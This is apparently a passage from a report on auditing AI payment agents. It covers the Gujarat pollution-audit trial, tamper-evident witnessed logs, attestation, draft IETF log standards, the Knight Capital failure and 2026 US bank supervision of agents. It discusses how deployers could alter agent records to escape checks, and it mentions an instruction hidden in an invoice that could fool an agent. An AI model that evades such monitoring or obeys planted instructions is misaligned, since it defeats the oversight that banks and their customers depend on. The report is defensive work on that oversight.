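Auditors in Gujarat had reputations too, and the head of the regulator said that the board knew the good ones from the bad. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared audit readings with backchecks for 17 audit firms that factories had hired under the old scheme. Fifteen of the 17 reported less pollution on average than the backchecks found, seven of them by a statistically significant amount. Reputation did not prevent this because the factory was the customer, and a dirty factory wanted an auditor known for leniency.

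A few accurate auditors survived, and they seem to have earned more. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of accuracy was associated with a 12% higher fee, although with only 17 firms this could be chance. Their clients also suffered fewer costly penalties. Duflo and colleagues think that cleaner factories hired strict auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide. A bank with a well-run payment agent might do the same, which would help its supervisor, but a bank whose bookkeepers approve everything in two seconds would still hire a more lenient auditor.

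Reputation may work better in other markets. Duflo and colleagues accept that audit firms have more reason to protect their names in an industry with a few large firms, but they think recent American experience shows that reputation is still not enough without oversight. Brundage and colleagues want to supplement reputation with rules that require auditors to disclose financial ties, observe cooling-off periods when staff move between auditor and client, and limit the other services they sell to clients. These rules are sensible, but Gujarat's old scheme also had rules against conflicts of interest, and auditors still falsified readings.

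### Attempts to copy the scheme

The regulator formally approved changes to its audits in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015 that cited the trial, according to 3ie, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which helped fund the research. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* says that the regulator adopted random assignment and a predetermined fee. Its adoption of these changes shows that a working regulator found the reform practical, but not that audits have stayed honest since. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that over a longer period the people doing backchecks might start to collude with the auditors.

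India's national rules adopt only part of the trial's design. The environment ministry's Environment Audit Rules took effect on 29 August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules will assign projects to auditors at random and bar auditors with personal, financial or professional links to a project. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest that payment creates, and leave fees to any guidelines the central government may issue. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* calls for pooled fees and for repeat audits by regulators. Random assignment may help without either, but if fees fall below the cost of the work, auditors will have the same reason to skip measurements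 as they had in Gujarat.

### What carries over to AI agents

The conflict of interest carries over most easily, because a bank can drop a strict auditor just as a textile mill could, and so can a company that pays for its own safety certificate. The trial also measured how often real auditors report what they find, which Ghanem and Al-Bander have to assume for internal and external auditors. But the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over. Everyone involved already thought the old system was broken, and many auditors were selling reports for less than the cost of an honest audit. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues expect less misreporting from the larger audit institutions, which are mostly non-profit and have more reputation to lose.

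Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI agents. In the first year in Gujarat, 42 certified firms took part, and any of them could sample a boiler's emissions. Far fewer people can audit an AI agent, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding experts with conflicts of interest could leave too few. An auditor also needs time to learn how a bank's systems fit together. The Gujarat researchers suggest assigning auditors to complicated clients for longer than a year, which seems sensible for agents too.

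A deployer could also weaken an independent auditor by limiting the audit's questions. Regulations in Gujarat fixed the format of the report, so factories had little to negotiate. METR, by contrast, had to agree on its seven questions with OpenAI. *Outsider Oversight* describes an audit in which Pymetrics, the hiring-software company being audited, helped frame the questions. Paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random would not have prevented that.

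Paying auditors for accuracy requires something that two auditors can measure in the same way. In Gujarat, the limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second engineer could check a reading against it. A second auditor could also count the payments over £10,000 that went out without approval. But it takes judgement to say whether a bookkeeper who approves a payment in two seconds is really deciding anything, and a bonus for agreeing with the other auditor might encourage both to give the safer answer. Their agreement would be even weaker evidence if they used the same AI model to read the logs.

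Backchecks cost about $180 per factory per year in Gujarat, which is cheap enough to copy. Duflo and colleagues advise against saving money by making them rare and the penalties harsh, because with fewer backchecks it is easier to bribe the people who do them. But the backchecks depended on being able to measure the pollution again. A boiler that pours out smoke on 1 March will probably still be doing so on 11 March, and anyone with the right instrument can measure it. The bookkeeper's approvals in March can't be observed again, so a second auditor would have to use the bank's log. That could catch a colleague who had skipped the work or left out bad news, but if the bank had altered the log, both auditors would read the same false entries and agree.

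An auditor could test some of the bank's claims directly, much as one can measure emissions from a smokestack. The auditor could arrive unannounced, have the agent attempt a payment of £26,000 and see whether the £25,000 cap blocked it. The result would show whether the cap worked that day, but it would be weak evidence of whether it worked in March. A clean reading on the day of an audit was similarly weak evidence of a factory's usual emissions if the factory knew the date in advance and could turn on its filters.

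Testing auditors with planted violations is easier in software than in factories. The report to the funder discusses an idea from Rahman's *But who will monitor the monitor?* (2012), which is to slip an extra $20 into a cash register and see whether the cashier reports it. Doing this with factories would mean encouraging some to pollute more, which the researchers thought might be impractical. With a payment agent, a supervisor could add ten unapproved payments to a copy of the March records and count how many the auditor found. Finding all ten would show that the auditor was diligent, but not that the bank's log was complete.

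## How an auditor can check an agent's record without trusting whoever keeps it

An auditor of AI agents can't observe past approvals and payments directly, so they work mostly from records, which the bank that keeps them may have changed. Cryptography can expose such changes, but it can't show that a record was true or complete to begin with. To check that, the auditor has to look outside the bank's log.

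### Four grades of evidence

The four evidence grades of Ghanem and Al-Bander differ in who could still falsify a record without detection.

- Grade 0 is the agent's own account, such as a monthly summary of the exceptions it found. Anyone involved could falsify it, including the agent.
- Grade 1 is an ordinary log that the bank or its software provider keeps. The agent cannot edit it undetected, but the provider can, and so can a member of staff with access to the host machine.
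- Grade 2 is a signed record in a witnessed log, whose fingerprint an outside party holds. Nobody at the bank or the provider can change the record afterwards without leaving a trace, but whoever runs the logging software could have entered a false record in the first place.
- Grade 3 is a record that a program produces under attestation, where hardware signs proof of which program and configuration ran. To falsify it, someone would have to defeat the hardware's protection or have the help of its manufacturer.

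An audit gets the grade of the weakest record that its opinion depends on. If the bank's payment records have grade 2 but the approval times come from an ordinary log, an opinion on whether approval came before payment has only grade 1. The grade does not cover the auditor's independence, which Ghanem and Al-Bander rate separately.

Nian and colleagues also rate the integrity of records from 0 to 3, but they give their top level to any log whose entries carry digital signatures. Without an outside witness, the same log would score only 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, because a bank that holds the signing key can alter an entry and sign it again. A deployer that advertises "level 3" logs should therefore be ready to say which scale it is using.

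### A witnessed log worked by hand

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software computes from a record. The same record always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one letter changes the fingerprint. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64-character fingerprints, but two-digit numbers are enough to show how a witnessed log works.

Suppose the bank's log for one morning has eight records. Record 3 shows that the bookkeeper refused a payment of £18,400, and record 4 shows that the money went out anyway. The logging software combines the records' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results the same way until one number remains. In this example, it multiplies the first number in each pair by three, adds the second and keeps the last two digits. Records 1 and 2 have the fingerprints 14 and 52, which combine to give 3 × 14 + 52 = 94.

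| Level | Fingerprints |
|---|---|
| Single records, 1 to 8 | 14, 52, 37, 80, 25, 61, 09, 58 |
| Pairs | 94 (records 1–2), 91 (3–4), 36 (5–6), 85 (7–8) |
| Fours | 73 (records 1–4), 93 (5–8) |
| Top | 12 (all eight) |

At noon, the bank sends the top fingerprint, 12, to an outside witness, perhaps its supervisor. The witness records the number and the time but learns nothing about anyone's payments.

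Months later, an auditor asks for record 3. The bank hands it over with three fingerprints: 80 for record 4, 94 for records 1 and 2, and 93 for records 5 to 8. The auditor computes the fingerprint of record 3 independently, gets 37, and works upwards:

- 3 × 37 + 80 = 191, so records 3 and 4 give 91.
- 3 × 94 + 91 = 373, so records 1 to 4 give 73.
- 3 × 73 + 93 = 312, so all eight give 12.

The witness also has 12, so record 3 was in the log at noon in exactly this form.

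Suppose a manager at the bank changes "refused" to "approved" before the auditor arrives. The altered record has the fingerprint 64, so the same three steps now give 72, then 54, then 55, which does not match the witness's 12. The manager could rebuild the whole log to agree with 55, and an auditor who had only the bank's copy would find nothing wrong.

In this toy version, the manager could also keep rewording the false record until its fingerprint happened to be 37, which would take about a hundred attempts. SHA-256 has so many possible fingerprints that nobody knows a practical way to do this.

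The proof stays short as the log grows, because each extra fingerprint doubles the number of records it can cover. A log of eight records needs three fingerprints, and a log of a million needs 20. With SHA-256, those 20 fingerprints take 640 bytes. An auditor can therefore check one customer's payment without receiving anyone else's.

The auditor must also check that later additions have not displaced earlier records. If eight more records arrive in the afternoon with a combined fingerprint of 40, the new top fingerprint is 3 × 12 + 40 = 76. Anyone who has the witness's 12 and 76 needs only the 40 to confirm that the morning's records are still there, unchanged. Ghanem and Al-Bander include this kind of check in the auditor's routine.

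Until the first fingerprint leaves the bank at noon, the manager could change anything in the log without leaving a trace. The bank should therefore send fingerprints often. One every minute for a year comes to only about 17 megabytes. The choice of witness matters more. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume the witness is honest, but a small software company that gets most of its income from the bank might agree to replace 12 with 55.

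### What attestation adds

The witness cannot tell whether record 3 was true when the bank wrote it. The bank could have programmed its software to log "approved" whatever the bookkeeper pressed. Attestation makes this harder. A protected part of the processor takes a fingerprint of the program and its configuration and signs it with a key that the bank cannot extract. The auditor checks that this fingerprint matches that of a version experts have reviewed, and that the key used to sign the log entries belongs to the same program. If both checks pass, the entries came from the reviewed program and not from a script imitating it.

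However, Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that attestation proves only which program and configuration ran, not that the program behaved correctly. An attested program would still record an approval that a thief gave on the bookkeeper's stolen phone. Ghanem and Al-Bander also cite a package of safety rules that shipped with most of them silently switched off. Attesting the package would not by itself have revealed this, so the auditor needs proof of which rules were loaded.

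Attestation is also hard to extend to the AI model. A bank that rents a model sends its requests to the developer's machines, and attestation of the bank's own software does not cover what happens there. Researchers are working on mathematical proofs that a given model produced a given answer, but Ghanem and Al-Bander do not think these proofs are ready for everyday use with the largest models.

Whether grade 3 is worth the extra effort depends on what the auditor suspects. In the basic version of Ghanem and Al-Bander's theoretical model for comparing audits, grade 3 catches nothing that grade 2 misses. When the model includes a provider that fabricates records before committing them to the log, every arrangement below grade 3 fails in the worst case. A witnessed log is probably enough for a supervisor who mainly fears a cover-up after an accident, but one who suspects the bank of faking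 records all along needs attestation or, often more simply, records kept by someone else.

### Intact records that mislead

A record that nobody has altered can still mislead if it leaves things out. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with figures from Certisyn, a company that provides verification infrastructure and applied their grades to its own register of public web addresses. Certisyn's software had read 3,413 addresses, some more than once, and fingerprinted the results. The company excluded 82 addresses because the software might have read only part of the content. For 74 of these, the software stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it would accept. For the other eight, it cut off compressed data at the same limit.

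A fingerprint can be correct even if it covers only half a page. Certisyn could sign that fingerprint, have it witnessed and produce it under attestation, and it would get grade 3, but only as evidence about that half. The same could happen at the bank if its export tool stops after 10,000 rows and the agent makes 11,000 payments in a month. The auditor would receive an authentic file that is missing the last 1,000 payments.

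Certisyn also found 298 pages whose fingerprints had changed between readings. Of these, 294 had stayed the same length, so a check that compared only lengths would have missed almost every change. Similarly, a bank that reconciles its agent's work by counting payments would miss a fraudster swapping one payee for another, because the count would stay the same. Certisyn's figures come from its own tests on web pages, so they don't indicate how often agents' logs are incomplete.

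To deal with this, Ghanem and Al-Bander adopt Certisyn's proposal that every important record should come with a coverage statement, which specifies whether the reading finished, what group of events the record came from, and what it excludes and why. For the payment agent, the statement might be that the export finished, that it covers all payments through the main payment service in March, and that it omits 212 test payments in which no money moved. Without a coverage statement, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the events in the record.

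This rule is sensible, but whoever made the record also writes the coverage statement. A bank that hides a second payment route from its log will hide it from the statement too. Even when a log is kept honestly, it can be unclear what is missing. Nian and colleagues note that their measure of coverage cannot distinguish an approval step that never happened from one that happened but wasn't recorded. They suggest that logs may need to mark the start and end of each phase of the agent's work.

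### A design that ties payments to records

Another approach, which *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes, is to build the system so that an agent can't act without leaving a record. The AI model can only suggest an action. A gateway checks the suggestion against a set of permissions and signs its decision. A separate component, the only one with the credentials to carry out actions, must get a sealed receipt from a recorder before it acts. If the gateway refuses an action, the record must show that the action was not carried out.

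Rhodes and Kang prove that, under these conditions, every action within the system's declared boundary has a record. The proof fails if any other credential works, such as one for an old service account that can still send money. An auditor would therefore need to establish who can move money, which is usually easier than finding what a log omits. The payment service can list the credentials it accepts, and the auditor can try the ones that should no longer work.

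Rhodes and Kang, who work for the company AlphaBitCore, tested a prototype on a single computer. Over 1,000 trials, the prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, a 66% increase for a single quick action but only 4% for a batch of 50 actions in parallel. They also tried to bypass the gateway and to replace, reorder or delete records, with 10,000 trials for each type of attack. The checking software rejected every doctored record and no genuine one. They admit that these results confirm the mechanism but don't prove it secure, because none of the simulated attackers managed to forge a signature. The design also depends on an honest recorder, so a bank that runs its own recorder would still need an outside witness.

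The record of a typical run of eight events compresses to 1.1 kilobytes, so 10,000 runs a day for 30 days take up about 330 megabytes. This excludes the emails, invoices and other material that the agent read, which Rhodes and Kang think could add ten to a hundred times as much. A bank could afford the storage, but it would be keeping a second, very durable copy of its customers' correspondence.

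Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this tension and recommend protecting only the records that an audit opinion will depend on. But the bank has to choose those records in advance. Before the March software update hid the account number from the bookkeeper, few people would have thought to keep a record of what her phone displayed.

### What other prototypes measured

Nian and colleagues combine three pieces of evidence on whether agents can be made auditable. They first scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security flaws, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the AI model without validating it. The scan did not measure log quality. Nian and colleagues infer that projects with such basic flaws are unlikely to keep trustworthy records. This is plausible, but several of the six projects are research software, so the results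 may be weak evidence about a bank's product.

Aegis, the software that caused the median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, can allow a tool call, block it or pass it to a person. In the reported tests, it blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Its checks delayed 99% of calls by no more than 23.1 milliseconds, which customers would not notice because an AI model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. The false alarms could be a bigger problem. At the same rate, an agent that makes 5,000 harmless calls a day would generate 60 false alarms, and the staff who review them may start approving everything.

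The last tests measured what an auditor can recover when the log is missing. The method leaves a faint statistical pattern in the words each agent writes, so someone with the right key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed about 82 to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, accuracy fell to 21 to 24%. Guessing among four to six agents would do roughly as well, but rival methods scored only 0 to 4%, so the measure may be stricter than it looks. The method identifies which agent wrote a passage but not whether anyone approved it, and the bank would have to install it before the log went missing.

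Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, ask what an auditor should conclude when the evidence runs out. Their work began in the legal department of a large aerospace company, where an employee without engineering training had built an agent that came to handle sensitive work. When someone asked how anybody would notice if the agent stopped working properly, and who would get the alert, nobody knew.

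Levy and Berger built an automated auditor by giving a hosted AI model its own instructions. The auditor sorts its results into confirmed findings, reproducible risks, unknowns and checks that do not apply. In four of the six scenarios they tried, the evidence showed a definite fault, such as a missing source document or an agent that no longer had an owner, and the auditor declared the agent not ready for use. In another, nothing showed whether the agent's sources were up to date, so the auditor reported the agent's readiness as unknown. In the remaining scenario, the agent's configuration was private, and the auditor listed the evidence it would need instead of claiming to have checked it.

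All six results matched what Levy and Berger expected, but they had written both the scenarios and the expected answers. They did not measure how often the auditor misses faults or reports faults that don't exist. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors whose performance has been measured to publish both rates together, because an auditor that flags everything never misses a fault. Levy and Berger's auditor also runs on an AI model, which can change without notice, like the agents it checks. Its most useful feature, the option to answer "unknown", does not require AI. An opinion that lists which of the bank's six claims the auditor could not verify would be more useful to a supervisor than one that omits them.

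### Two draft internet standards

If every bank and software company designs its own log, auditors will have to learn a new format for each client. Two proposals for common formats are before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that the user, the agent and any outside service each keep a record of their part in a task, with a shared identifier linking the records. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. With three sets of records, an auditor could find where the request went wrong. An earlier version of the draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI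 Agent Delegation and Interactions*, specifies that services should record each request as they received it, not as the agent reported it. Both versions make an outside witness optional. One company may play several of these roles, and the earlier version warns of collusion when an agent's host also runs its recorder.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) sets out a format in which each record contains the fingerprint of the previous one. If the agent crashes, it must log the gap when it resumes. To protect privacy, the format stores fingerprints of the agent's inputs and outputs instead of the originals, and lets the deployer delete a record's contents while leaving a marker in its place. An auditor therefore has to get the original invoice from somewhere else to use its fingerprint. Signatures are optional and the basic format has no outside witness, so the bank could alter a record and recompute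 every fingerprint after it. Ghanem and Al-Bander would give such a log grade 1.

Both drafts are individual submissions that the IETF has not adopted, so neither has any official standing yet. Kühlewind and Birkholz published their current version on 7 September 2026 as an informational document, and it expires on 11 March 2027 unless they renew it. Sharif hopes to turn his into a formal standard, and his current version, of 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027. A proposed IETF meeting, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, would also discuss a draft charter for a working group. A regulator that wanted to require a standard log format today would have to write its own or risk relying on one of these drafts.

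### Evidence that needs no cryptography

Some of the best evidence about an agent is in the records of outsiders who have never heard of it, such as a timber merchant it paid and the merchant's bank. An auditor should compare these records with the agent's log. Looking in the log for each payment that suppliers received will reveal any the log leaves out, and asking suppliers whether they received the logged payments will reveal entries that somebody invented.

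The auditor should question the suppliers and receive their answers directly, because the bank could alter any reply that passes through it. This takes time. Some suppliers will not answer, and their banks will usually need permission before they disclose anything. The other party should also be outside the deployer. The payment service that sends the money keeps records too, but if it belongs to the same bank, the same manager may be able to alter both those records and the agent's.

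Suppliers cannot help check the bookkeeper's approvals, but her employer, the furniture maker, can. As the bank's customer, it could keep its own copy of each approval, which would be evidence that the bank does not control. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose something similar for users. The copy should include the payee, account number and amount as they appeared on the screen. Preferably, it should come from something other than the bank's app, since the bank decides what its app saves.

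Re-performance works best for simple rules. A short program can match approvals to payments, and because it shares no AI model with the agent, an instruction hidden in an invoice cannot fool both. But the program can share other weaknesses with the bank's software. If it gets its data through the export tool that stops at 10,000 rows, it will miss the same thousand payments. Ghanem and Al-Bander make the same point about any checker that reads its data through the deployer's connection.

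Repeating the agent's reasoning is harder. Rhodes and Kang show that a replay gives the same result if the software always responds identically to the same inputs and the record includes everything that influenced it. An agent that runs on a rented AI model may well meet neither condition. An auditor who gets a different answer would not know whether the log was false or the model had responded differently this time. Checking whether the payment complied with the rules is usually better than checking whether the agent would make it again.

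Unannounced tests, such as the attempt to pay £26,000, can also reveal gaps in the log. The auditor knows the attempt happened, so a week later they can ask the bank for that day's log and check whether the attempt is in it.

If the bank's log left out one event in ten at random, just 30 test events would have a 96% chance of exposing the gaps, since the chance that all 30 were recorded is 0.9^30, or about 4%. But gaps are rarely random. A log that misses every action taken through one tool will pass any number of tests that use other tools, so the auditor should spread the tests across tools, times of day and kinds of action. The tests must also look like ordinary work, or the bank could take special care to record them.

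### Matching claims to evidence

The bank would not need all of this for an agent that pays £40 stationery bills. For one that handles large payments, the bank would probably spend more on people to write to suppliers, run tests and read the results than on the cryptography.

The table lists the six claims that the bank's risk manager made about the payment agent. The bank will keep the full records for each claim. The last column names who else should hold something, so that the bank cannot change its copy unnoticed.

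| Control claim | Evidence that would support it | Who should hold the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot send more than £25,000 in one payment or £60,000 in a day | All payments that left the account in the period; unannounced attempts to exceed each limit; a history of changes to the limits | Payees' banks (payments); the auditor (test results); an outside witness (fingerprints of the change history) |
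| It can use only one account and one mailbox, and has no credential for sending money by itself | Lists of every working credential, which the auditor obtains directly from the mailbox provider and the payment service; failed attempts to use the agent's login elsewhere | The mailbox provider (access log); the auditor (credential lists and test results) |
| A person approves every payment above £10,000 and every payment to a new payee | An approval for each such payment, with the time, the time taken to decide and the details on the screen; the auditor's own matching of approvals to payments | The customer whose staff approve the payments (copies of approvals); payees' banks (payments); an outside witness (fingerprints of the approval log) |
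| Monitoring software detects odd patterns and alerts staff | Test payments in a suspicious pattern to an account the auditor controls; a random sample of past alerts, with what staff did about each | The auditor (list of test payments); an outside witness (fingerprints of the alert log) |
| The bank logs every action, along with any approval | Payments that suppliers received and actions that the auditor triggered, each traced to an entry in the log; a statement of what the log covers | Payees' banks (payments); the auditor (list of test actions); an outside witness (fingerprints of the log) |
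| Staff can shut the agent down within a minute, and queued payments stay in the queue | An unannounced drill with payments waiting, which the auditor times; confirmation that none of them arrived | The auditor (timings and list of queued payments); payees' banks (absence of payments) |

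## Finance: Knight Capital's trading controls and the 2026 supervision of bank agents

An auditor can test every control a deployer claims to have and still not notice that one is missing because the deployer never thought of it. This happened to the reviewers at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker. They checked the firm's trading controls, and the chief executive signed a certificate about them in March 2012. Five months later, Knight's software made trades that cost the firm more than $460 million. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI, but the case matters for AI agents because Knight let software commit its money at high speed and senior people vouched for the controls.

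### Forty-five minutes on 1 August 2012

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the failure step by step. Knight agreed to it without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its SMARS router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. The router had a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counting to another part of the router's code, and nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop sending orders.

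In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so Knight meant to delete the old code. A technician installing the new code missed one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. When the market opened at 9:30, customer orders reached the eighth server and set off Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached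 the router.

While processing 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes, resulting in over four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other stocks that it did not own. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%, so other investors traded at distorted prices.

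Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but the monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router. While the router was still trading, technicians looked for the fault and removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set off Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so a well-practised shutdown could have prevented most of it.

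### A review that started from the wrong list

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 for brokers that can send orders directly to trading venues. These brokers must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm or a customer past a pre-set credit or capital limit. They must also describe the controls in writing and review their effectiveness at least once a year. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

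Knight's compliance department began its first assessment before the rule took effect in July 2011. Together with business and technology staff, it listed Knight's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied. The assessment did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that the monitoring tool could not stop an order. The written description of the controls also omitted one trading desk until July 2012, although that desk had made erroneous trades in the preceding months.

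Later reviews were no more effective. Staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to note that it existed. A senior member of the business unit concerned had to approve the reviewers' work. In October 2011, a desk accidentally traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight made changes to prevent a repeat of that mistake, but did not examine more broadly whether its systems could send erroneous orders.

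The chief executive's certificate of March 2012 stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC ruled it defective because it did not certify that Knight's controls actually complied. The wording was a drafting error that the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar error, and all nine believed that Knight complied.

Knight had a strong reason to review its controls properly because its own money was at risk. The conflict of interest that spoiled Gujarat's pollution audits therefore explains little here, although having business managers approve reviews of their own units can't have helped. The main problem seems to be that the reviewers started from a list of Knight's existing controls instead of asking what could go wrong.

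An outside auditor could have made the same mistake. Repeating every check on Knight's list might only have confirmed that the listed controls worked. The market access rule is a better starting point because it specifies what the controls must achieve. An auditor could have asked Knight to demonstrate that its systems would block an order that would take the firm past its capital limit, and Knight could not have done so.

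The hypothetical bank's six claims about its payment agent have a similar gap. Suppose the agent pays the same £9,000 invoice six times in one day, two hours apart. Each payment is below the £10,000 approval threshold, the £54,000 total is below the daily cap, and the payments are too far apart to trigger the alert for several payments within an hour. The furniture maker would lose £45,000 to the five duplicate payments even if all six claims were true.

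An audit would probably not have found the outdated eighth server, because Knight only began installing the new code five days before the failure. But it could have found that Knight didn't require anyone to check such installations. The SEC thinks a written procedure requiring a simple double-check could have averted the failure.

### The consultant Knight could not dismiss

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls and the way it developed software, on terms that limited its influence:

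- Knight chose and paid the consultant, but the SEC's staff could object to the choice.
- Knight could not dismiss the consultant without the staff's written approval.
- The consultant could not take any other work from Knight during the review or for two years afterwards.
- Knight had to provide access to its files, records and employees.
- The consultant had to send the report to Knight and the SEC's staff at the same time.
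- If the two could not agree on a recommendation, Knight had to accept the consultant's version.

The consultant then had to certify that Knight had carried out the recommendations and that its controls were reasonably designed. Within another 180 days, the consultant had to review how Knight was enforcing them and give a final opinion. This process comes close to an independent audit of both the design of the controls and their use.

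The arrangement has two weaknesses by the standard of the Gujarat trial. Knight still paid the consultant, and nobody had to repeat any of the consultant's tests. But the SEC largely removed the consultant's incentive to please Knight, which auditors in Gujarat had because factories could hire them again the next year. The order predates the consultant's work, so it is not evidence of how well these terms worked in practice.

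The consultant also came in only after Knight had lost the money. The market access rule leaves the yearly review to the broker, and Knight's case shows that such a review can be of little use. A supervisor that wanted an outside check on a bank's payment agent could require a consultant on much the same terms before the agent goes live.

### What American supervisors expect of bank agents

The market access rule gave the SEC definite requirements to enforce, but the main documents that American bank supervisors issued on AI in 2026 are much looser.

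The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) on 17 April, replaced 2011 guidance on how banks should test and monitor their quantitative models. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. It would therefore cover a credit-scoring model, but not the payment agent or the ordinary code that enforces the agent's £25,000 cap. Even where the guidance applies, it is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies planned to follow it with a request for information on banks' use of AI.

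Meanwhile, examiners were already asking banks to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report from June. A central concern was whether a system could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits. One source said that AI came up in every bank examination. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

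By October, the questions were more specific. Reuters' sources, in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), said that the three federal agencies wanted to know:

- what limits banks place on AI systems
- how banks monitor and approve the systems' actions
- whether banks can track and audit an agent's decisions
- what stops an agent from exceeding its authority
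- whether people remain involved in key decisions
- how banks can shut an autonomous system down

These questions match the hypothetical bank's six claims almost one for one, which suggests that supervisors are worried about the right things. But the PCAOB ranks asking questions as the weakest form of evidence, and Knight's managers would have answered such questions confidently in July 2012. The sources were anonymous and the agencies declined to comment, so it is unclear how often examiners test the answers.

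On 4 November, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes it as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. The framework has sixteen components under six pillars. In Steptoe's summary, the pillars cover purpose (what the bank permits an AI system to do), risk (the consequences of failure), control (the safeguards), oversight (who is accountable), resilience (how the bank would keep operating) and assurance (whether the controls are effective).

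The framework also describes four risk tiers. The lowest is for tools that people fully control and that expose no sensitive data, and the highest is for partly or fully autonomous systems with a high impact on consumers or finances. According to Greenberg Traurig, the framework does not prescribe a scoring formula or fixed controls for each tier, but higher-risk uses may warrant tighter limits on autonomy, more substantive human oversight and more rigorous testing. Steptoe adds that human oversight should be meaningful, which depends on whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. For example, the bookkeeper had the authority to intervene but not enough information, because the phone hid the account number.

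The resilience and assurance pillars matter most for an audit. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* summarises them together, saying that banks should consider testing their controls, keeping records good enough to reconstruct significant AI actions, and having procedures to suspend a system or reverse a harmful action. This is close to what an auditor would ask for, except that a bank might meet the standard for records with an ordinary log, which it could rewrite.

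The OCC wrote the framework for its own examiners. It is not binding and creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations. Sheppard's *OCC Issues Examiner Framework For Banks’ Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

An auditor needs a standard to judge a bank against, and a list of steps the bank could consider is hard to use as one. The auditor would have to rely on the bank's own claims, and so might miss the same kind of gap that Knight's reviewers missed. But the OCC calls the framework a "living document" and expects to update it, which makes sense while the technology is changing so fast. A detailed rule written in 2026 could soon require the wrong controls, and a small bank with one low-risk tool should not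 have to meet the same standard as a large one with hundreds of agents. A short rule about outcomes could avoid both problems. The market access rule, for example, specifies what brokers' controls must prevent and leaves much of the method to the brokers.

Brokers have had some guidance on AI agents since December 2025, when FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, published its annual oversight report. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, note that the report treated AI agents as a separate supervisory category for the first time. FINRA says that firms remain responsible for decisions that generative AI influences, and that they should consider restrictions on what agents can do.

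### A lender that had to explain its agents' decisions

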